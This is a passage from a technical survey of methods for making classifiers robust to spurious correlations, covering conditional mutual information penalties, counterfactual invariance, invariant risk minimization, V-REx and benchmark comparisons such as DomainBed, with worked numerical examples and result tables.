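Shuffling within the smiling group produces the combinations that would occur if the subspaces were independent given smiling. If even the best discriminator can't tell shuffled representations from intact ones better than chance, the two distributions are equal and the CMI is zero. The unconditional method shuffles across the whole batch. If sex and smiling match in 90% of examples, clean subspaces would match in 90% of the intact representations but only 50% of the shuffled ones. The discriminator could use this difference to tell them apart, and the encoder could remove the difference only by discarding correct information.

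When the correlation is strong, the discriminator has little evidence to use. Suppose that in a batch of 100 faces, about 45 of the 50 smiling people are men and five are women, and that the smile subspace also records sex perfectly. In the intact representations, the sex recorded in the smile subspace always agrees with the sex subspace, but after shuffling it disagrees about 18% of the time. The best discriminator is therefore right only 59% of the time, compared with 75% if the attributes were uncorrelated. If every smiling person were a man, shuffling would change nothing and the method could not detect the leak.

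Funke and colleagues avoid variational autoencoders (VAEs) in these experiments because the usual VAE objective encourages unconditional independence, which would work against the CMI penalty.

### Experiments on digits and faces

Funke and colleagues compare three objectives: the classification loss alone, the same loss with an unconditional MI penalty, and the loss with the CMI penalty. They begin with synthetic data with two, four or ten binary attributes, where the CMI solution stays accurate at all the correlations and noise levels they tried. They confirmed that a discriminator could do no better than chance on this solution. However, they inserted the correct encoder, which they knew in advance, instead of training one, so the result supports the condition but does not test the algorithm.

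The experiment on digits does train the encoder. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, and the network has to identify both. In training the digits usually match, and at test the correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Irregular patches cover part of each digit, so when the network cannot identify one digit, it can do better by guessing that it matches the other. The patches are grey because a black patch would be invisible against the black background and could make an 8 look like a 3.

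This task is more symmetrical than Colored MNIST, where one attribute is a shape and the other a colour, so the result cannot be explained by a difference in how easily a network learns shape and colour. The encoder is a small three-layer network whose ten outputs form two five-dimensional subspaces. Ordinary training and the MI penalty both failed when the correlation changed, while accuracy with the CMI penalty was much more consistent across correlations and amounts of occlusion.

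For the experiment on real photographs, Funke and colleagues selected faces from CelebA so that the correlation between the attributes Male and Smiling ranged from 0 to 0.8. They chose these attributes because neither causes the other. They tested the networks on faces where the correlation was absent or reversed. They chose the learning rates using validation faces with the training correlation, so the choice did not depend on knowing the shift. The penalty made little difference at low correlations and helped more at medium and high ones. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions on the validation faces at a correlation of 0.8.

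| Group | In training | Ordinary training | MI penalty | CMI penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, not smiling | Common | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Men, smiling | Common | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women, smiling | Rare | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Men, not smiling | Rare | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The CMI penalty cut the error rate for non-smiling men from 49% to 25%, but roughly doubled the error rates for the common groups. On faces with CelebA's natural mix of attributes, the error rate for non-smiling men fell from 51% to 29%.

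If both sexes are equally common and half the faces are smiling, the error rates in the table imply the following average accuracies.

| Correlation in use | Ordinary training | MI penalty | CMI penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, as in training | 92% | 75% | 90% |
| 0 | 77% | 78% | 85% |
| −0.8 | 63% | 81% | 79% |

The MI penalty gives the best result when the correlation reverses, but its accuracy on faces like the training data is poor. To make its predictions of sex and smiling independent, the network has to assign many common faces to the rare combinations. These mistakes matter less when the correlation reverses, because the common faces become rare.

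The CMI penalty reduces the fall in accuracy from 29 points to about 10, so it does not remove the dependence completely. If its conditions held exactly on new faces, the errors for each attribute would not depend on the other attribute, and the two common groups' error rates would add up to about as much as the two rare groups'. With the CMI penalty, the totals are 18 points for the common groups and 44 for the rare groups, compared with 9 and 82 with ordinary training.

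These results come from a small network with 50 units per layer, trained on 10,260 images of 64 × 64 pixels. They are not comparable with the ResNet-50 results on the hair-colour task. A stronger encoder might make fewer mistakes on the rare faces even without the penalty, or might more easily produce representations that the discriminator misclassifies.

Funke and colleagues also trained networks with one number per subspace at a correlation of 0.8, then measured disentanglement on faces where the two attributes were uncorrelated. The DCI score was 0.46 with ordinary training, 0.60 with the MI penalty and 0.81 with the CMI penalty. CMI also did best on most of the other scores, although all three methods were nearly the same on a measure of robustness to interventions on the attributes.

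### What the method requires

Because the method conditions on attributes, someone has to know what they are and label them. Funke and colleagues reply that each image does not need every label. For example, shuffling the smiling faces requires labels for smiling but not for sex. In a further experiment on CelebA, they reduced the labels for each attribute from 10,260 to as few as 513. If the two sets of labels were drawn independently, only about 26 images would have had both. The CMI penalty still did better than the other two objectives under correlation shift, on average over three runs. However, the attributes themselves still have to be known in advance.

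The attributes must also be discrete, because step 2 selects images with exactly the same value. Many attributes of practical interest are discrete, such as object class, the hospital a scan came from or the kind of background. For a continuous attribute like age, one could shuffle among people of similar ages, but some dependence would remain within each age range.

Another drawback is that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of attributes and the number of values each one has. With CelebA's forty yes-or-no attributes, each batch would need eighty separate shuffles, while the unconditional penalty needs one. Rare values are also a problem. If 1% of people have some attribute value, a batch of 100 contains on average one such person, who has nobody to exchange subspaces with.

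The penalty also removes reliance on every correlation between the chosen attributes, whether or not the correlation is likely to change. Funke and colleagues respond that in some applications it is clear which correlations to ignore, for instance when a person's race or gender should not affect a decision. Where it is not clear, they suggest first comparing several environments to find out which correlations shift. The choice matters because ignoring a stable correlation lowers accuracy whenever the data are noisy, as the Gaussian example shows.

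### When the assumed graph is wrong

Conditional independence does not require the common-cause premise. If one attribute directly caused the other, the chain between the subspaces would still pass through both attributes, and knowing either one would still break it. But there would be less reason to ignore the correlation, since a direct causal relation may well hold in new data.

A second connection between the subspaces is more harmful. Blur in a photograph, for example, weakens the evidence about both smiling and sex. Even among smiling people, the strength of the evidence in one subspace therefore predicts its strength in the other. This makes the CMI positive even though neither subspace encodes the other's attribute, and the penalty would train the encoder to leave its uncertainty out of the representation.

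Hu and Chen study another such connection, in which an attribute value covers several subtypes. "Walking" might include strolling and walking briskly, and some people may do much more of one than the other. If the subtypes $m_1$ of the first attribute correlate with the second attribute among examples with the same first attribute value, so that $I(m_1; s_2 \mid s_1) > 0$, then requiring $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0$ means that either $z_1$ loses information about the subtype or $z_2$ loses information about the second attribute. The proof follows the one for the unconditional penalty, with subtypes in place of attributes.

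Hu and Chen tested this on coloured digits, where the label is whether the digit is even. About 90% of the 4s and 3s are red, compared with 10% of the 8s, 2s and 9s. Colour is therefore only weakly correlated with whether a digit is even, since 37% of the even digits and 50% of the odd ones are red, but strongly correlated with which digit it is. The other image datasets have similar built-in correlations, which they reverse at test time. The last four datasets contain sensor recordings, and their test data come from people or operating conditions absent from training, so they partly test diversity shift.

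| Dataset | Ordinary training | CMI given the attribute | CMI given discovered subtypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 79.2% | 58.5% | 85.2% |
| Coloured clothing | 77.8% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Dogs on indoor and outdoor backgrounds | 55.6% | 53.0% | 68.3% |
| Human activity (UCI-HAR) | 71.2% | 71.4% | 86.2% |
| Human activity (RealWorld) | 64.6% | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Human activity (HHAR) | 80.8% | 80.2% | 88.4% |
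| Machine faults (MFD) | 72.7% | 78.8% | 90.7% |

On the coloured digits, the original CMI penalty scored more than 20 points below ordinary training. Roth and colleagues' factorised support also scored below ordinary training, at 66.5%. On the sensor data, where nobody added a correlation with subtypes, the CMI penalty roughly matched ordinary training on three datasets and beat it by six points on the fourth.

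The theorem alone does not explain the poor results on the digits. A subspace that encoded only whether a digit is even would satisfy the original condition and classify every digit correctly, even without the subtype. The penalty also reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 70.9% on data with the training correlation, so difficulty in training against the discriminator may be part of the cause. Occlusion could also contribute, because some digits are harder to recognise than others when partly covered, and removing these differences also removes information about the label.

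To preserve the subtypes, Hu and Chen sort the representations within each attribute value into clusters and apply the CMI condition inside each cluster. A cluster that mixes two subtypes can make the next clustering worse, because the penalty erases the difference between them. Their method therefore learns weights for the shuffled examples that preserve the information needed for classification, and uses the pattern of weights to decide which clusters to split. On the coloured digits, a version that clustered the representations only once scored 79.0%, no better than ordinary training. The full method and the original CMI penalty took the longest to train of the methods they compared.

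*CAD-VAE* (2025) changes the condition in a different way. It replaces the attribute label with a learned code for what the two attributes have in common, and minimises the CMI given that code. Conditional independence would also hold if the common code recorded both attributes completely, so something else has to limit what that code records.

### Conditioning on the past instead of on labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It often sees only images, and nobody labels the objects in them. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the attribute label with the agent's own past. They treat each number $z_t^n$ in the representation at time $t$ as a separate feature and minimise

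$$I\big(z_t^n;\, z_t^{-n} \mid z_{t-1}^n,\, a_{t-1}\big)$$

where $z_t^{-n}$ contains all the other features and $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action. The reasoning again uses a causal graph. Two features of the present scene are correlated because of earlier states and actions, so knowing enough of the past should separate them. The actions alone are not enough. An action depends on all the features the agent saw, so knowing it creates new dependence between them, and the condition must also include the past of one of the features.

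In theory, the condition must include the whole history since the start of the episode. Dunion and colleagues use only the last step, because longer histories slowed learning in their tests. Past features are continuous, so two moments rarely have exactly the same past. The method finds the moments with the most similar pasts and shuffles among them, so the conditions no longer have to be discrete.

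They tested the method on simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. The object in each task has two versions, which differ in length or joint position and need different control strategies. In training, one version is blue 95% of the time and the other is green 95% of the time. When the colours changed, adding the penalty to an existing algorithm, SVEA, raised total reward by an average of 77% across the tasks, measured before any further learning. The penalty also improved performance during training, but increased running time by 67%.

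On the cart and pole, the method outperformed both an unconditional MI penalty and a version of Funke and colleagues' method that had access to the true attributes. Dunion and colleagues explain the second result by the added difficulty of training attribute classifiers. They also tested 216 new colours, and the average reward rose from 220 to 692.

The condition does not rule out features that mix properties that stay the same throughout an episode, such as the colour and length of the pole. Such a feature would also stay the same, so its previous value would predict it perfectly and the CMI would be zero. The improvement in these tests may therefore depend partly on changes within an episode, on the approximate matching of pasts, or on the random alterations that SVEA makes to the images. The experiments cover only correlations with colour, and Dunion and colleagues expect that correlations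 lasting over many steps, such as those in background videos, may need a longer history.

### The right independence depends on the causal direction

Conditioning on the label is not always correct. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch and colleagues start from a requirement on single examples. Let $X(a)$ be the input as it would have been if the attribute had had the value $a$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

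$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

For example, a prediction of whether readers will find a shoe review helpful should not change when the review's sentiment changes from positive to negative. Researchers see only one version of a naturally written review, so they cannot check this requirement directly. But they can check for statistical patterns that the requirement implies. Which patterns it implies depends on how the data arose.

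| Causal direction | Why the attribute and label are associated | What the prediction must be independent of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label causes the input, as when a reviewer's rating shapes the text | A common cause or selection | The attribute, among examples with the same label |
| The input causes the label, as when the text earns votes for helpfulness | A common cause, without selection | The attribute, over all examples |
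| The input causes the label | Selection, without a common cause | The attribute, among examples with the same label |

The last row also requires that the parts of the input affected by the attribute add nothing useful once one knows the attribute and the rest of the input.

The second row differs from the first because the label is now an effect. Suppose people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. Across all reviews, writing quality may be unrelated to sentiment. Among reviews with many votes, however, a badly written one probably got its votes because it is about a book, so it is probably positive. Conditioning on votes therefore creates a dependence between quality and sentiment, and penalizing that dependence would make the model less likely to use quality.

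If a website selects which reviews to keep based on their votes and sentiment, quality and sentiment can become dependent in the remaining data. Conditioning on the votes removes this dependence.

Photographs usually belong in the first row, since a person's hair colour determines the pixels and not the other way round. Funke and colleagues' condition agrees with the table for photographs, because if the subspaces are independent given the label, then the prediction is also independent, given the label, of any attribute that the other subspace determines. Colored MNIST does not fit any row, because the digit's shape determines the noisy label, and the label determines the colour. Conditioning on the label is still correct, because shape and colour are independent given the label.

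Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for different attribute values. They measured this difference using maximum mean discrepancy, either over all examples or separately within each label. In one test on Amazon reviews, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a spurious signal about the rating. Ratings shape the text, so the correct penalty is the one within each label. With this penalty, changing the signal changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. The other penalty lowered that share to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of it also harmed accuracy.

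They then used the reviews' natural sentiment as the attribute. For predicting helpfulness, where the text causes the label, the penalty over all examples made accuracy more stable when the correlation changed. An unpenalised model did worse than chance when the correlation differed most from the one in training. For predicting whether a product belongs to the clothing category, where the label causes the text, the penalty within each label worked better. The penalty over all examples made that model more sensitive to changes of sentiment than no penalty did.

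Another test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" often accompany the label "contradiction". Applying the penalty within each label greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered average accuracy, while applying it over all examples did not help. When the within-label penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair and its worst-group accuracy fell to 0%.

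Even the correct pattern does not guarantee invariance, because the pattern describes averages over examples, while invariance must hold for each example. Requiring invariance can also discard information that is useful in every domain. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful, but a predictor that must not respond to sentiment cannot use detail that comes from enthusiasm. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss remains the best invariant predictor after a shift, under assumptions that include an unchanged distribution of labels, though a predictor that is not invariant may do better.

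### Using the meaning of the label

All these penalties need examples that break the correlation. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training data with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. If the task changes to classifying the background, with 0 for water and 1 for land, the images and numerical labels stay the same, but the background becomes the core feature and the bird the spurious one. A method that receives only the images and numerical labels therefore cannot determine which task to learn.

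The tasks differ in their superclass, the broader category their labels belong to, which is "bird" for one and "background" for the other. Before training with their method, SupER, Liu and colleagues give the word "bird" to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and compute which parts of each image CLIP uses to recognise a bird.

1. A β-VAE encodes the image, and the method divides the codes into a relevant and an irrelevant part.
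2. A separate classifier predicts the label from each part.
3. A penalty makes the relevant classifier depend on the regions that CLIP associates with the superclass, and the irrelevant classifier on the rest of the image. The method obtains the second map by subtracting the first from 1, because CLIP handles descriptions such as "not a bird" badly.
4. A penalty on large weights encourages the relevant classifier to use many features instead of a few.
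5. After training, the method discards the irrelevant classifier.

The last two steps follow from a theorem about a linear model with two sets of features that are strongly correlated in training and uncorrelated at test time. The best strategy for the worst case is to use only the set that generates the label if one knows which set that is, and to use both if either might generate it. The theorem assumes the features are already divided into relevant and irrelevant ones, so it does not show that CLIP's guidance divides them correctly.

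Liu and colleagues report better results than strong alternatives on several benchmarks, especially when the test data contain groups missing from training. The method doesn't need attribute labels for the training images, but it depends on CLIP, which has learned spurious correlations of its own. They argue that prompting CLIP only with "bird" limits this problem, because the word applies to every image and so can't help distinguish waterbirds from landbirds.

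The guidance identifies regions of the image, so it is best suited to spurious attributes outside the object. In Colored MNIST, the same pixels show the digit's shape and colour, so a map of where the digit is cannot separate the two. The β-VAE might still put them in different codes, but its objective rewards statistically independent codes, which is the wrong target when shape and colour are correlated.

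## Looking for features related to the label in the same way in every environment

Penalties based on conditional independence work only if somebody has named the spurious attribute in advance. Data from several hospitals or countries may make naming it unnecessary, because a spurious attribute usually predicts the label better in some places than in others. With invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a representation on which the same final layer is the best possible one in every training environment.

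### One final layer for all environments

Let $R^e(w \circ \Phi)$ be the average loss in environment $e$ when the final layer $w$ follows the encoder $\Phi$. The representation meets the requirement if some final layer satisfies

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

With squared error or cross-entropy, the best final layer outputs the average label of the examples that share a representation, provided it can be any function. The requirement then means that a given representation implies the same label probabilities in every environment. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, where the colour code disagrees with the label on 20% and 10% of the images, these probabilities are:

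| What the representation records | Example | Label 1, 20% flips | Label 1, 10% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Digit from 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | Red | 80% | 90% |
| Shape and colour | Red digit from 5 to 9 | 92% | 96% |
| Nothing | Any image | 50% | 50% |

Shape meets the requirement, while colour and the combination of the two do not. A representation that contains no information about the input also meets it, so IRM selects the qualifying representation with the lowest total loss.

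Arjovsky and colleagues also give an example with three numbers, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

$X_1$ and the noise $N_1$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. $N_2$ has variance 1 in both, so $X_2$ is by far the better guide to $Y$. Least squares gives these weights:

| Inputs | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
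| --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression from $X_1$ has the same weight in both environments. It is also the only one that stays accurate if the process that produces $X_2$ changes, for example because a measuring instrument breaks.

Some older approaches would fail to select $X_1$. Minimising the loss in the worst environment is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, and every such average favours $X_2$ here. Requiring the representation to have the same distribution in both environments would exclude $X_1$, because the variance of $X_1$ doubles from one environment to the other.

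### From the requirement to a penalty

Checking the requirement directly would mean finding the best final layer for every environment each time the encoder changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the requirement with a penalty, which they derive in four steps.

1. An obvious penalty is the squared distance between the final layer and the best one for each environment. Suppose the representation is $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the final layer is $(1, 0)$, which ignores the second entry. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best final layer is $(0.09, 0.91/c)$. Its second weight is 91 at $c = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $c$ shrinks, although the penalty is zero at exactly $c = 0$. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the right answer.
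2. The best final layer for squared error solves the equation $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. The squared difference between the two sides is a better penalty. In the example it is $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero.
3. This version has a loophole. Dividing the representation by 1,000 and multiplying the final layer by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same but divides the penalty by a million. To close the loophole, they fix the final layer.
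4. They fix it at the number 1, so the encoder's output is itself the prediction. For linear models, they prove that this excludes no invariant predictor. For other losses, the difference in step 2 becomes the derivative of the loss with respect to the fixed number.

The resulting objective, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

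The penalty is positive whenever multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in some environment. Suppose a network gives red images the score $s$ and green ones $-s$, so that its confidence is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. If colour and label agree on a share $a$ of the images, the derivative of the cross-entropy is

$$s\,(p - a)$$

A network that uses colour cannot match both 80% and 90% with a single confidence. At 85% the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. For a network that uses shape, $a$ is 75% in both environments, so a confidence of 75% makes the penalty zero. But the colour rule's loss, added over the two environments, is 0.28 lower than the shape rule's, so $\lambda$ must be about 20 before the shape rule has the lower objective.

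The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with this penalty were 70.8% accurate in the training environments and 66.9% accurate at test. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached only 17.1% at test, and networks that saw only grey digits reached 73.0%. IRM therefore removed most of the dependence on colour. Some remained, particularly for images that gave extreme outputs, possibly because these images are too rare to estimate their label probabilities reliably.

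### Requiring equal losses

Variance risk extrapolation, or V-REx, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a simpler penalty. It adds a multiple of the variance of the losses across environments:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(\Phi)\big)$$

In Colored MNIST, the colour rule at 85% confidence has a loss of 0.51 in one training environment and 0.34 in the other. The shape rule has a loss of 0.56 in both, so the variance of its loss across the two environments is zero.

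This works because the labels are equally noisy in every environment. V-REx fails in the example with three numbers, where the label noise differs between environments. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ gives a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Using $X_2$ as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both, so V-REx selects the spurious input however large $\beta$ is. IRM excludes $X_2$, but only because the best weight for predicting $Y$ from it differs slightly between environments.

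*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) also uses a variance-based penalty, but reports the worst accuracy over several test environments instead of the accuracy in one. This is useful on Colored MNIST because a network that learned the colour rule backwards would score 90% in the usual test environment, higher than a network that recognises every digit correctly.

### When nobody recorded the environments

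Many datasets do not record where each example came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed a way to infer environments in 2021:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep this model fixed, and divide the training examples into two sets so that its IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Treat the two sets as environments and train a new model on them with an invariance penalty.

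If the reference model relies on colour in Colored MNIST, step 2 tends to put the images whose colour matches the label in one set and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in the first set and is always wrong in the second. Shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of the images in both sets, because shape and colour are independent given the label.

The method depends on the reference model relying on the spurious attribute. If the labels had 10% noise and the colours had 20%, a reference model trained in the ordinary way would rely mostly on shape. Step 2 would then tend to separate the images whose shape matches the label from those whose shape does not, and the new model would learn to ignore shape.

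### A zero penalty without invariance

The IRMv1 penalty tests only one change to the final layer, multiplying every score by the same factor. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could pass this test and still have a low loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that such a predictor can, even in very simple problems.

One can build such a case from Colored MNIST by lowering the label noise to 10% and using squared error with labels 1 and −1. In this example, one rule always predicts the label indicated by the shape, with a score of size 0.96 if the colour agrees and 0.29 if it does not. The table compares this rule's loss with that of the best rule that uses only shape.

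| Colour flips | IRMv1 penalty of either rule | Loss, shape only | Loss, shape and colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (training) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 20% (training) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 90% (test) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

Both rules have zero penalty, and the one that uses colour has a lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects it however large $\lambda$ is. More environments of this kind would not help, because the derivative is a linear function of the flip rate, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them. The rule that uses colour is still right as often as the shape rule, but its confidence is badly wrong at test, because when shape and colour agree in the test data, the label matches them only half the time.

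This failure occurs only when label noise is below about 15%. At the original noise level of 25%, the only rules of this form with zero penalty are the shape rule and the rule that scores every image 0. IRM's success on the standard dataset therefore depends partly on how noisy the labels are.

### How many environments are enough

For linear models with $d$ inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a representation of rank $r$ that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere if there are at least $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments. With 20 inputs and a rank of 10, that is 12 environments. In many of their experiments, two were enough. They suggest that in such problems only the right features can relate to the label in the same way across as few as two environments.

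*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that IRM can fail to remove spurious features unless there are more environments than such features. Suppose there are two spurious measurements and two environments. In the first environment, one measurement is the label plus noise and the other is three times the label plus noise. In the second, the factors are swapped. Each measurement's relation to the label changes, but their sum is four times the label plus noise in both environments. A representation that includes the sum is invariant in training and predicts better than the core feature alone, so it scores better under IRM's objective. A third environment, such as one where both factors are 1, can rule it out.

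*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also shows that, for nonlinear models, IRM is not guaranteed to improve on ordinary training unless the test data are close enough to the training data. A flexible network can ignore the spurious features on inputs similar to the training examples and use them everywhere else. The penalty does not prevent this because it is computed only on the training examples. The problem does not appear on Colored MNIST, because every combination of shape and colour in the test set also occurs in training.

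Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how different the environments are. For each spurious feature $j$ and each value $x$ of the core features, they take the feature's average in every environment and let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between the highest and the lowest. The separation is

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \Delta_j(x)^2\big]}$$

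In a linear model where each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple depends on the environment, they find a critical number of examples per environment:

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $k$ the number of core dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Well below $n^*$, no method can reliably find the core features. Above it, the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of examples.

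The total number of examples needed is $n^*$ times the number of environments, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ cancels out of this product. Spreading the same number of examples over twice as many similar environments therefore does not help. Doubling the separation cuts the total needed to a quarter. If the multiples are the same in every environment, the core features cannot be identified even with unlimited data.

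The comparison between a few diverse environments and many similar ones is limited because $\gamma$ can be large even when the environments do not differ at all in some spurious direction. For example, the two swapped measurements have a large separation, but their sum behaves identically in both environments. The formula for $n^*$ therefore also assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction. In this model, that requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, which agrees with the earlier objection to IRM.

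In synthetic tests, Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the true core features a method selected. They varied one factor at a time.

| Change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
| Core features from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

The usual setup has 4 core features among 20 inputs, so a random selection would score 20% on average. The method therefore did no better than chance at a separation of 0.1.

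The image tests are harder to interpret. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting has no shared bias in training, while the "low diversity" setting has a strong one. From low to high diversity, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% to 86% with IRM, but rose more with ordinary training, from 68% to 84%. Much of the gain may come from the weaker correlation rather than from more informative environments. On a version of Colored MNIST with zero separation, IRM still beat ordinary training in the worst group, by 61% to 54%. The theory cannot explain this advantage, because the environments were identical.

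### When finding the feature takes too long

Even if the data determine the core feature, a computer might not find it in reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues prove this for an artificial family of problems, under an assumption about computational difficulty.

1. The label depends on a long list of inputs only through one weighted sum of a few of them.
2. A further input is spurious. It equals the label times a factor that depends on the environment, plus noise.
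3. A search through all candidate directions finds the right sum from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
4. Any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, and which finds the sum even roughly from that many examples, would also solve a hidden-pattern problem. The theorem assumes that no such algorithm can solve it.

The planted clique problem motivates the assumption. In a large group of people, any two know each other with probability one half, except that a few secretly chosen people all know one another. The task is to find the chosen people. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this if their number is well below the square root of the group's size. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from this belief.

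The difficulty comes entirely from the first part of the construction, because the weighted sum would be just as hard to find without the spurious input. So the theorem is better evidence that core features can be hard to learn than that spurious features are hard to remove. Zhou and colleagues also describe conditions under which fast methods succeed, for example when the spurious features' correlations with the label visibly change between environments. They think Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds approximately meet this condition.

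### Choosing the settings without test data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how well such methods work under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets, using their testing software, DomainBed. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training environments, average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method. Large networks, varied image alterations and careful tuning had made ordinary training a much stronger baseline than in earlier papers.

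This result is weaker evidence about correlation shift than about diversity shift, because Colored MNIST was the only one of the seven datasets whose environments were built to differ in the relation between images and labels. The environments in the other six differ in such things as drawing style, rotation or camera location.

On Colored MNIST, the choice of settings determined the outcome. The table gives accuracy in the environment with 90% colour flips, including results from Ye and colleagues, who compared sixteen methods in *OoD-Bench*.

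| Experiment | Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Test environment | 17.1% | 66.9% |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Each training environment held out in turn | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | Test environment | 29.9% | 60.2% |

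A network that relies on colour scores about 85% on held-out training images, while one that ignores colour can score at most 75%. Choosing the settings by this accuracy therefore discards the networks in which IRM succeeded. Holding out a whole training environment does not help, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments.

Ye and colleagues used test data to choose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA for this reason. But a developer who has labelled examples from where the model will be used could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the advantage by allowing each method only twenty checks of test accuracy, one for each combination of settings, and they do not consider even this a valid benchmark. The 60.2% is evidence that IRM works on Colored MNIST with some combination of settings, but a developer without test data would not know which one. Gulrajani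 and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

The benefit mostly disappeared on real photographs. Ye and colleagues also included GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups or environments with the highest loss.

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
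| V-REx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| GroupDRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |

Every method on CelebA was tuned on test data, so tuning does not explain why IRM fell behind there. The differences on NICO are within the experiment's random variation. IRM averages 73.0% across the three datasets and ordinary training averages 63.1%, but nearly all of the difference comes from Colored MNIST.

Ye and colleagues connect the result to the theory that IRM helps only when the test data resemble the training data. Memorisation could also contribute. If a network gives every training image a score of 10 in favour of the correct label, each image adds less than 0.0005 to the derivative in the IRM penalty. The penalty is then almost zero whichever features the network uses, and so is the variance that V-REx penalises. The noisy labels of Colored MNIST make memorisation harder, because the network would have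 to memorise every flipped label.

### Adding a reversed environment

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) combines the IRM penalty with conditional independence. Salaudeen and Koyejo point out that a representation can be invariant in training even if it omits some causes of the label, as long as those causes do not vary between the training environments. If those causes change later, the model fails.

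The TCRI method learns two representations. The same final layer must work with the first representation in every environment, while the second can have a different final layer in each. The model is trained to predict the label as well as possible from both together, with a penalty for any dependence between them among examples with the same label and environment. Two causes of a label usually become dependent once the label is known, so splitting them between the representations would incur this penalty. The causes should therefore end up together in the first representation, which is the only one used after training.

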